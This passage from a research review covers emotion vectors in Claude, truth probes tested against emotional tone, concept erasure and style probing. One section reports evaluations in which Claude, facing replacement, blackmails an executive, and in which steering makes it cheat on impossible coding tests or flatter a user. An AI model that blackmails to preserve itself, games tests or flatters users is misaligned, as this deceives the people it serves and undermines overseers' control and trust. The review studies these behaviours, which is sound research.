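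In a second version, used to compare layers, a cheerful user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the projection onto "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap was largest at the colon before the reply. Claude had to combine the number with the drug to produce this gap, but it need not have reasoned about toxicity, since texts that mention 8,000 mg of Tylenol are probably mostly about overdoses.

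The dose experiment reverses the library example by changing the fact and keeping the tone. If a direction tracked only tone, the projection onto it would be the same at both doses. But in the later layers, the "terrified" vector seems to track how alarming the situation is, even when the user sounds delighted. This is evidence against the idea that Claude's emotion vectors record tone separately from the facts. To measure how much the wording adds, researchers would need to test a frightened version of the same message at each dose.

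Another prompt has two versions that differ only in one loaded word. A user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the big anniversary party they are throwing tomorrow. At "hard" or "good", the early layers differed most. Over the sentence about the party, the early layers hardly differed, but the late layers still had a higher projection onto "happy" in the "good" version. This gap peaked at "throwing", near the start of the sentence, and stayed small through the rest. It was large again at the colon before the reply, where Claude has to respond to either a thriving couple or a struggling one.

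The researchers also compared users who say they feel an emotion with users who say they don't. In early layers, the projection at the emotion word was similarly positive in both cases. In late layers, it stayed strongly positive when the user affirmed the emotion but dropped almost to zero when the user denied it. In GPT-2, by contrast, negation reversed the sign of the projection onto the sentiment direction. A value near zero makes sense for a specific emotion, because a person who isn't angry may be calm, sad or bored.

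Sixteen further prompts described two people with different emotions and then mentioned both again. At a word such as "her", the projection onto the vector for that person's emotion was low in early layers and higher in later ones, while the projection onto the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Since "her" is emotionally neutral, Claude must have retrieved the emotion from the earlier description.

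All these prompts are consistent with early layers representing the emotional associations of the current word and later layers representing its meaning in context. However, the layer-by-layer results for the dose and the marriage each come from a single template, so they show that context can change the projections in this way, but not how consistently it does so across ordinary text.

### The tone read and the tone prepared

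To separate the tone of a user's message from that of the coming reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's advice. In another, the user complains that Claude's last answer was a waste of time.

The researchers measured projections onto the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon before the reply. The two sets of projections were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The projection onto "loving" was higher at the colon in every scenario, whatever the user's mood.

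They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the projections over those tokens. These averages correlated more strongly with the projections at the colon (r = 0.87, or 76% of the variance) than with those at the user's full stop (r = 0.59, or 35%). So the colon, the last token before the reply, seems mostly to reflect the tone Claude is about to use rather than the tone it has just read.

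The exact figures are less certain than the difference between the positions. There were only eight prompts, and if the correlations pool several emotions, they partly reflect the general warmth of Claude's replies. The colon is also closer to the reply than the full stop is, and the question "What do you think?" comes between the two marks. The measure of the reply's emotion is another projection onto the same vectors, not a reader's judgement of the text.

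The prepared tone also depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At the colon, Claude's emotion projections before and after this stage correlated at 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised the projections onto "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered those onto "playful" and "enthusiastic", with larger changes in later layers. When a user called Claude basically perfect, the earlier version replied that it was flattered, and the final version that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

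#### Present speaker and other speaker

Claude might also represent the user's emotions and its own along different directions. To test this, the researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the AI each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed separate vectors for each party's emotion during the human's turns and during the AI's turns.

The vector for the human's anger during the human's turns closely matched the one for the AI's anger during the AI's turns. Both were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the other party's anger. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore seems to distinguish emotions by whether they belong to the current speaker or the other party, rather than by whether they belong to the user or the Assistant.

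Steering suggests that the vectors for the other speaker's emotions also partly encode an appropriate response. After the greeting "Hi, Claude", Claude apologised for an inconvenience when the researchers added the other-speaker vector for anger, and offered reassurance when they added the one for fear. But some steered replies made little sense, such as a welcome to a luxury car dealership when they added the one for surprise.

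This makes it harder to find a single direction for tone. A probe trained on angry messages during the writer's turn may miss the same anger while Claude composes its answer, because the information then lies along a different direction.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage. When Claude writes a story, for instance, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the Assistant's at the end. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a different representation that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even while the speaker talked about something else.

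They generated conversations and stories, each with an introduction that described how one speaker felt. They then trained a single logistic regression on activations from that speaker's turns to identify the emotion out of 15 possibilities. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. These are the results on the 10% of texts kept out of training:

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
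| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

These figures are weaker evidence for a lasting emotional state than they appear on their own. When the researchers ran the classifier on a large collection of natural documents, even the highest scores were very low, and the passages that received them had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that the classifier may have learned peculiarities of its training data.

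The way the researchers made the dialogues suggests what those peculiarities might be. In four of the five conditions, a language model wrote the speaker's words from instructions that included the emotion, so traces of it could have leaked into the text. In the fifth, which used neutral topics, the researchers attached new introductions to existing conversations. This rules out such leakage, and accuracy was far lower. It was still well above chance, but attention heads could have copied the emotion from the introduction, which names it. Testing on held-out dialogues from the same generator can't reveal either problem.

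Sofroniew and colleagues don't rule out a lasting emotional state. Claude might represent one in a way that a linear classifier can't read, or it might recalculate the emotion when needed by attending to earlier tokens. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, also takes the strongest current evidence to be about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

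Vectors computed from the dialogues about hidden emotions had high projections where a person might be expected to feel an emotion but doesn't express it, as in "I am not angry". In one test, the prompt stated that a man was afraid because someone had threatened to kill him. Without steering, he admitted his fear. When the researchers added the hidden-fear vector, he replied, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." They interpret these vectors as representing a way of speaking that deflects an emotion, rather than a concealed feeling.

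### Steering preferences and behaviour

To test whether Claude uses the emotion vectors, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They combined the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

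Activities that Claude preferred tended to have higher projections onto "blissful" (r = 0.71) and lower ones onto "hostile" (r = −0.74). One exception was the top-rated activity, openly admitting uncertainty, which had a smaller "blissful" projection than converting units did.

The researchers then steered Claude while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. They applied each vector at a strength of 0.5, or half the length of a typical activation. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard chess scale, Claude would then choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had tracked preferences before steering.

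The correlations for "blissful" and "hostile" were about the same across layers, but steering with these vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A probe could therefore detect this emotional information at many layers where changing it would barely affect Claude's choice.

A strength of 0.5 is very large, however, and the paper's appendix shows that it can change what Claude describes. The researchers asked Claude to describe helping someone defraud elderly people. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, Claude called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the answer no longer mentioned fraud and was about making someone's day brighter. The change in Elo scores may therefore partly reflect lost information about the activity rather than a changed attitude to it.

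#### Sycophancy

The experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, used strengths from −0.1 to 0.1. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. The researchers chose these vectors for the emotions they represent, whereas others have extracted directions for sycophancy itself.

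In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses. With "loving" at 0.1, it suggested that the user might paint with "extraordinary intuition" and called the ability a profound gift. With "loving" at −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering.

Steering with the "loving" vector made Claude's tone warmer, but it also removed the explanation, which changed what Claude presented as true. Claude may have learned that affectionate speakers avoid contradicting people, or the vector itself may contain some tendency to agree.

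#### Blackmail and cheating

In another evaluation, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In one such scenario, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 0.05 raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%. Since vectors of equal strength had opposite effects, general damage from steering can't explain both results. Positive or negative sentiment alone can't explain them either, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail.

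The researchers also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they increased the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

Subtracting the "calm" vector produced capital letters and exclamations along with the cheating. In one example with the "desperate" vector added, Claude cheated but its writing showed no emotion. An emotion vector can affect what a model does without affecting its tone, so a calm transcript doesn't show that the projection onto that vector is low.

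### Checking the results outside Anthropic

Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on Claude's activations because it is a closed model. Anthropic's staff chose the prompts, extracted the vectors and ran the steering experiments on their own company's product. But they published the instructions for generating the stories, which made Ogunlana's replication possible.

Barenholtz also compares word associations with language models more directly, for pain rather than emotion. Tagliabue and colleagues had extracted a pain direction from 25 open models using a similar method, and released their sentences. On the main set of sentences, static word vectors separated pain from other experiences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models, whose figures came from the best of many layers. The word vectors did much worse at telling pain from intensely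 positive experiences (AUC 0.66 to 0.71), while the pain direction separated the two in all 25 models. Vocabulary therefore explains much, but not all, of what such directions can classify.

Tigges and colleagues' results on the open models GPT-2 and Pythia also support parts of the account of context. The prompts about Tylenol and marriage are short enough to run on any open chat model. There, researchers could measure projections and also patch the late-layer activation at "throwing" from the "good" marriage prompt into the "hard" one, to see whether the reply becomes more cheerful.

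## Crossing truth with wording

The Tylenol prompts vary a fact but not the tone, and replacing "reduced" with "slashed" does the reverse. Neither comparison shows whether a model represents the fact the same way in both tones. Testing this requires all four combinations of true or false content with neutral or loaded wording. Truth is only one aspect of factual content, but it is convenient because researchers can label it and already know how to probe for it.

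### Why the test needs all four combinations

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the four kinds of text have these averages:

| | Neutral | Loaded |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (1.4, 2) |
| False | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 2) |

Subtracting false from true gives (2, 0) in both columns, so the truth direction is the same in both tones. Subtracting neutral from loaded gives (0.4, 2) in both rows. The cosine similarity between the truth and tone directions is 0.4/√(0.4² + 2²), or about 0.2, so they are not quite at right angles. Truth and tone are still separate in the sense that changing one does not change the direction that represents the other.

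The slight overlap affects a probe's threshold. Loaded texts score 0.4 higher than neutral ones on the first coordinate. With a shift this small, a truth probe trained on neutral texts, with its threshold at 0, can still classify loaded texts correctly. If loaded wording added 1.4 instead, false loaded texts would score 0.4 and the probe would classify them as true. Its AUC among loaded texts would still be perfect, since every true one would score higher than every false one.

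Now suppose a researcher has only encyclopaedia entries, which are true and neutral, and hoaxes, which are false and loaded. The mean difference between them is (1, 0) − (−0.6, 2) = (1.6, −2). The two averages score 1.6 and −4.96 on this direction, so the midpoint is −1.68, and the probe separates its training texts perfectly. It then fails on the other two kinds:

| Text | Score | Probe's answer |
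|---|---|---|
| True, neutral (training) | 1.60 | True |
| False, loaded (training) | −4.96 | False |
| False, neutral (held out) | −1.60 | True (wrong) |
| True, loaded (held out) | −1.76 | False (wrong) |

Both errors are small, so with individual texts scattered around these averages, the probe would do slightly worse than guessing on the held-out kinds. Testing it on more encyclopaedia entries and hoaxes would not reveal the problem.

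Three kinds of text are not enough either. From the first three averages, the researcher could predict that false loaded texts lie at (−1, 0) + (0.4, 2) = (−0.6, 2), but would need real examples to confirm it. If false loaded texts were at (3.4, 2) instead, the truth direction in loaded texts would be (−2, 0), the exact opposite of the truth direction in neutral texts.

A single equation covers all these cases. Let τ be 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and let s be 1 for loaded texts and −1 for neutral ones. The average activation is then

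a = m + τt + se + τsx,

where m is the overall average, t is the effect of truth, e is the effect of tone and x is their interaction. In the example, t = (1, 0), e = (0.2, 1) and x = 0. To estimate x, subtract the true–false difference in neutral texts from the one in loaded texts and divide by four. If x is close to zero, the model represents truth in the same way in both tones.

### Truth and grammatical polarity

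Researchers have run this four-way test with negation in place of tone. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wanted to explain why truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They took true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated each by inserting "not". They then recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12 of the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and approximated each one as

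â = μᵢ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and μᵢ is the average for one topic and polarity. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. This direction is the interaction term x from the equation above, and μᵢ includes the effect of negation itself.

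On topics kept out of training, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC close to 1, for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, because nothing in its training data distinguishes them. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

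*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The balance between t_P and t_G changed with depth. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers t_G became dominant as t_P's share fell. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on affirmative statements about cities from layer 4, but their AUC on negated ones was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10.

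Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but polarity alone could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. The product τp is 1 both for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. This suggests that t_P separates sentences whose city and country belong together from those whose city and country don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The early layers may match Paris with France before the negation takes effect in later layers. Similarly, GPT-2's sentiment projection for "You never fail" became positive only after the first few layers.

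In a third study, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote each fact in four forms and computed separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. If the two true–false differences are equally long, a cosine of −0.415 means that the part that reverses under negation is about 2.4 times as large, in squared length, as the part they share. The shared part was still enough to classify well. This is one independent researcher's work on one small model, but the reversal agrees with the results from larger models.

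Vicidomini also shows why the last token should be the same in every version. Each sentence in the main experiments ended with a full stop. When the researcher removed it from affirmative pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", the last token became the answer word. The AUC at the embedding layer, before the model did any computation, then rose from 0.500 to 0.534 on average across six models.

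These results concern negation, not emotional tone. Inserting "not" reverses what a sentence asserts, so a model must treat negated statements differently to judge them correctly. Changing "reduced" to "slashed" leaves the cut at 12 percent, so a large interaction between truth and tone would be much more surprising. The negation studies provide a method and a warning about probes trained on one kind of wording, but they don't estimate how much tone affects a model's representation of truth.

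### The nearest experiments on tone

Nobody seems to have published a test that trains a truth probe on neutral statements, applies it to emotionally loaded ones and covers all four combinations of truth and wording. The closest experiment is in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, where Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether news articles were real or fake. The articles came from three collections, and GPT-3.5 had rewritten each in four styles: objective, neutral, sensational and emotionally triggering.

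The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a provisional answer and a confidence level at every layer without training a probe. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Objective and neutral rewrites made little difference, changing the calibration error by −0.026 to +0.100 across the nine pairs of model and collection. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised the error by 0.216 to 0.404 and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. The damage appeared in the upper layers, where the models form their answers (from about layer 22 of 32 in Llama and Mistral).

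A second test used fake articles rewritten in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. These are the two combinations that the probe in the worked example got wrong. In the most damaging version, Llama's accuracy on one collection fell from 86.9% to 37.1%, and accuracy was significantly below 50% for all nine pairs. The models behaved much like a probe that had learned to associate sober writing with truth.

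Singh and colleagues do not report errors separately for real and fake articles, but another of their comparisons suggests that many of Llama's errors were real stories it called fake. On the same collection, Llama's accuracy was about 37% when the real articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and about 59% when they imitated *The Sun*. The fake articles were the same in both cases and made up half the collection, so Llama's accuracy on real articles must have differed by about 44 percentage points between the two styles.

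The experiment has three weaknesses as a test of fact against tone:

- It measures the models' answers. A model could represent truth and tone separately and still combine them when it answers.
- A model often can't know whether a news report is true, and may have little besides style to go on. Relying on tone in that situation is different from confusing it with a known fact.
- The rewrites inherited their labels from the original articles, so a true report that GPT-3.5 exaggerated would still count as true.

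The researchers acknowledge that sensational rewrites may be so unusual that they would harm performance on any task. They recommend a control in which the models classify the same articles by topic.

#### Confident and hedged wording

Confidence is easier to vary than emotion, because a writer can add "certainly" or "perhaps" without changing the rest of the sentence. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) did this with false claims about a user's access rights, such as "Alice's clearance is admin." In a small text-embedding model, a linear probe distinguished hedged from confident claims with 100% accuracy on new names, and another probe distinguished "admin" from "viewer" equally well. Both properties are thus easy to decode, at least in such simple sentences. Separation also requires that a probe for the access level trained on confident claims work on hedged ones, which these results do not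 show.

A low cosine similarity is not conclusive either. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports Miao and Ungar's finding that a linear probe for a model's accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction for the model's stated confidence. But in the equation above, t and e can be at right angles while the interaction x is large.

Other studies cross truth with confidence but measure only behaviour. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gives each answer a confident, a neutral and a hedged version, and human annotators mark whether it is correct. *AfriSyCo* (2026) crosses whether a suggested answer is correct with whether the prompt endorses it, and compares the effect of endorsement on correct and incorrect suggestions. This is the same difference of differences that estimates x. Confidence markers can affect answers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto,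 2023) inserted 50 such phrases into questions and found that expressions of high certainty lowered accuracy by 7% compared with those of low certainty. Researchers could run the same kinds of sentence through an open model and record its activations.

### Removing tone and looking for truth

A second test is concept erasure, in which a researcher removes tone from the activations, then checks whether a probe can still decode truth and whether the model still answers factual questions correctly.

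One method is iterative null-space projection (INLP), the repeated directional ablation that Abraham and colleagues tested on restaurant reviews. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used INLP to try to remove information about whether an answer is correct from five models, but after 32 rounds the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. R-LACE, which learns a single projection, brought it down to about 0.5.

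*LEACE* (2023) solves the linear problem in one step. If loaded and neutral texts have the same average activation, no linear classifier can do better at telling them apart than one that ignores the activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, it replaces each activation h with

h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

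where δ is the difference between the two averages, m is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together.

In the worked example, δ is (0.4, 2). If the four averages are the whole dataset, LEACE moves both true averages to (1.2, 1) and both false averages to (−0.8, 1). This removes the difference in tone and keeps the distance between true and false at exactly 2. Ordinary directional ablation would reduce that distance to 1.96, because the tone direction has a small component along the truth direction.

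The result depends on fitting LEACE to all four kinds of text. If the researcher fitted it only to true neutral and false loaded texts, LEACE would move both to (0.2, 1), erasing the difference in truth along with the difference in tone.

#### What researchers have erased so far

No published study seems to have erased emotional tone and then measured factual truth, but several have done part of this. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase sentiment from BERT. This reduced the distances between matched sentences by 2.6% to 7.2%, depending on the layer, while random removals of equal size changed them by less than 1%. Erasure passed 8 of 11 behavioural checks of whether it affected only the intended concept. The study also erased negation and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), but not truth.

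Studies of properties other than tone suggest that content can survive the removal of form. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased information about language from embeddings of Swiss court summaries. The separate clusters of German and French texts merged, and erasure never reduced performance at matching translated texts. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased grammatical information from a translation model and found that it became only slightly worse at translating individual words. However, language and grammar are easier to separate from content than tone is, since few people would say that translating a fact changes it.

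Removing truth from a model takes more than erasing one direction. When Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities no longer worked on other topics. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that erasing one kind of truth damages other kinds unevenly, which suggests that different kinds of truth share some directions but not others. Erasing tone might therefore leave truth about geography intact but damage truth about topics such as politics, where loaded language is more common.

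The effect of erasing a concept also depends on which layers it is erased from. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) used a version of LEACE to erase truth from five layers at a time, and accuracy changed noticeably for only a few ranges, mainly layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. If erasing tone from one range of layers left factual answers unchanged, the model might simply not use those layers to judge truth.

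LEACE also has two limits that matter for tone. First, it removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so a more flexible classifier may still recover the tone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to remove what flexible classifiers can detect as well. After it erased gender from short biographies, three kinds of flexible classifier predicted gender with accuracy within about 3 points of always guessing the more common one, and could still identify the person's profession 73% to 75% of the time. Second, LEACE suits only concepts that can meaningfully be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies it to whether a patient has a symptom but not to gender or occupation, where each value is the presence of something. On this view, it makes sense to erase the difference between loaded and neutral wording, but it is less clear whether it makes sense to erase the difference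 between praise and blame.

### Do truth directions depend on context?

Researchers who test truth against tone assume there is a truth direction stable enough to test. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) challenged this assumption in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing other sentences before the statement they probed. One item is about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and its premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there.

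Relevant premises moved the probes' outputs in the right direction. A logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B, trained without premises, gave statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But an unrelated premise typically changed the probability 0.90 times as much as the relevant one, and a string of random characters changed it 1.04 times as much. Training the probe on statements with premises lowered these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52.

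The researchers also moved the activations of premises along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B. As expected, this changed the probability of the statements that followed, by up to about ten percentage points. So the model seems to use something close to this direction when it combines statements, although irrelevant text can disturb it.

#### The reply: probes learn the wrong mixture

One reply is that context has changed the probe's output more than the model's representation of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. They tested probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B. One probe's AUC fell from 0.901, when the instructions alone revealed which answers were true, to 0.328, when correct and incorrect answers followed the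 same instructions to play the character.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers made tests that set truth against another property. In one, the instructions asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets. The wrong answer followed this instruction, while the correct one was in round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly ranked the wrong answer above the correct one. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on one involving a character's private beliefs.

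They then trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on questions the model was instructed to answer wrongly. It scored 1.000 on the brackets test and 0.976 on the role-play test. A usable truth direction had therefore existed all along, but the earlier training data had failed to isolate it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same argument about models instructed to deceive. It recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts and then applying one frozen direction to each, because a below-chance score alone does not show that the model no longer represents the truth.

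A change of context can also shift scores without rotating the direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain statements still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with an AUC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. Only the offset differed. A new threshold would correct this offset, which is like the 0.4 that loaded wording adds in the worked example.

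The reply does not explain everything. Von Klinski and colleagues designed their training data to break the associations they tested, so the perfect scores are unsurprising. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe was almost perfect on all three tests of this kind but scored 0.171 on the role-play answers, so it must also rely on something that nobody has identified.

Retraining the probe does not always help either. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, negation, unusual word order or translation, and trained new probes on each altered version. On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96. They did worse as the text became less predictable to the model, even on standard benchmark questions that the model could answer correctly. Because the probes were retrained each time, the decline can't be explained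 by a mismatch between an old probe and new wording. The study did not alter tone, but loaded sentences may also be less predictable than neutral ones, so a test of tone has to allow for that.

### A direct test of fact against tone

The missing experiment is feasible on open models. It could take statements like those in the negation studies and add an evaluative word that doesn't change whether they are true: "The city of Paris is in France", "The wretched city of Paris is in France", and the same two sentences with "Italy" in place of "France". The researcher would record the activation at the full stop that ends each sentence. Half the loaded sentences should contain praise, such as "magnificent", so that loaded wording is not always negative.

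The model has to know the facts, and in open-ended completion Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered only 32% of the 200 prompts that Vicidomini took from a standard collection. People would also need to check that the evaluative word does not change whether they judge the claim true. Some readers may feel that "The wretched city of Paris is in France" is neither simply true nor simply false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trains probes with more than two categories, which could allow for such cases.

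The next step is to train a truth probe on neutral sentences, freeze it and apply it to loaded sentences about new topics, then repeat this in the opposite direction. At each layer, the researcher would report three measurements:

- The AUC within each tone shows whether the frozen direction still ranks true above false.
- The accuracy with the original threshold shows whether tone shifts the scores.
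- The cosine similarity between the true–false differences in the two tones shows whether the direction rotates. Since sampling noise alone keeps it below 1, the comparison should be with the similarity between two random halves of the neutral facts.

Adding a rare but unemotional word, such as "aforementioned", would show how much of any change comes from adding an unusual word. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides a method for varying confidence. It assigns hedged, neutral or confident wording at random, independently of whether an explanation contains an error, and checks that the edits do not also change properties such as length.

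Finally, the researcher would fit LEACE to all four kinds of sentence, use it to erase tone, and ask the model whether each claim is true. As a control, the researcher would erase an unrelated property that takes up as much of the activation, as Khan and colleagues recommend for emotion. If the frozen probe works equally well in both tones but the model labels more true sentences false when their wording is loaded, the model represents the facts separately from tone, but tone influences its answers. Erasing tone should then correct some of those answers. If the probe fails across tones, and a probe trained on both tones also fails, the model has no single linear representation of truth that works in both.

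## Holding content fixed while style changes

A researcher can change the sentiment of a sentence about Paris by adding "wretched" by hand, but a novelist's or columnist's style only becomes apparent over many sentences. Studies of style therefore mostly use existing texts, which also differ in topic. A probe that distinguishes Herman Melville from Jane Austen may only be detecting that Melville's passages are about whales. The same problem arises with genres, since recipes and court rulings share almost no subject matter, and with partisan news outlets, since they choose different stories. Testing the probe on new passages doesn't help if Melville's new passages are also about whales.

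Researchers usually hold content fixed by using a parallel text, which gives the same content in several styles. English translations of the Bible are convenient because they match verse by verse. Psalm 23 begins "The LORD is my shepherd" in the King James Version and "Jehovah is my shepherd" in the American Standard Version.

### How much content a style classifier keeps

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, used such translations to vary how much a classifier could gain from reading the topic. They cut each translation into passages of five verses and trained a classifier to identify the translation. They controlled the overlap α, the share of each translation's passages that also appear in the others. If each of two translations supplies 100 passages and α is 0.4, then 40 passages appear in both versions and 60 in only one. Formally,

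α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S),

where C is the passage and S the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation, which is 1 bit for two equally common ones, and I(C; S) is how much of it disappears once the passage is known. A shared passage leaves the whole bit uncertain and an unshared one leaves nothing uncertain. Knowing the passage therefore removes 1 − α bits on average, which gives back α.

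The test passages were all new, so memorising which passage went with which translation would not have helped the classifier. But the researchers assigned the unshared passages in sequence. If that sequence follows the order of the Bible, then at zero overlap one translation supplied earlier books and the other later ones, so the classifier could tell the translations apart by subject.

These are the results for two translations, where guessing gives 50%:

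| Overlap in training | Accuracy at the same overlap | Accuracy at full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier with the best score in the middle column had learned almost nothing about style. Sharing a fifth of the passages barely changed that score and removed only part of the shortcut.

The researchers then measured how much content remained inside each classifier, using what they call a cross-style content retrieval probe:

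1. Freeze the classifier and save the 256 numbers it computes for each passage just before its answer.
2. Train two linear maps, one per translation, that compress these numbers to 64. Training pulls the two versions of the same passage together and pushes different passages apart.
3. For each passage in one translation, find the nearest passage in the other. The match is correct if both are the same passage.

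The probe matched more than 70% of the passages when the classifier had trained with no overlap, and fewer than 10% when it had trained with full overlap. The decline was gradual. All the classifiers started with similarly high retrieval accuracy, but by the twentieth round of training it was below 20% for full overlap and still above 80% for no overlap. The same trend held for two translations that were not in the classifiers' training data.

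Liu, Du and colleagues conclude that full overlap removes most of the content. That is probably right, but the probe has to pick one passage out of many, so even a score below 10% may be well above chance. The score also counts only exact matches. A classifier could fail to distinguish passages about two different battles and still detect that both are about war.

The larger limitation is that the experiment used RoBERTa-large, which reads a whole passage at once and does not generate text. The researchers also fine-tuned all its weights for this one task, and it lost information about content because the task no longer rewarded keeping it. A generative model needs that information to continue a passage, and a probing study leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the experiment does not show whether such a model represents style and content separately. It is still relevant to probing because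 a linear probe trained on authors who write about different topics can also rely on topic instead of style. The translations differ much more in old-fashioned grammar and vocabulary than in attitude, so the experiment hardly tests tone.

Another way to hold the topic fixed is to ask a model the same question repeatedly. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) collected 30 answers to each prompt and used PCA to find the main directions along which their activations differed. A language model labelled these directions, and the researchers compared the labels with style changes requested by eight people. Precision was 72.8% with activations from Qwen3.5-4B, but 38.4% with a separate text encoder's embeddings of the finished answers. The directions found in the embeddings mostly tracked length and shared vocabulary. Few studies of style include such a text-only baseline. However, the encoder is a much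 smaller model built to compare meanings, so the gap may come as much from the choice of encoder as from any information that only activations contain.

### Style vectors for individual users

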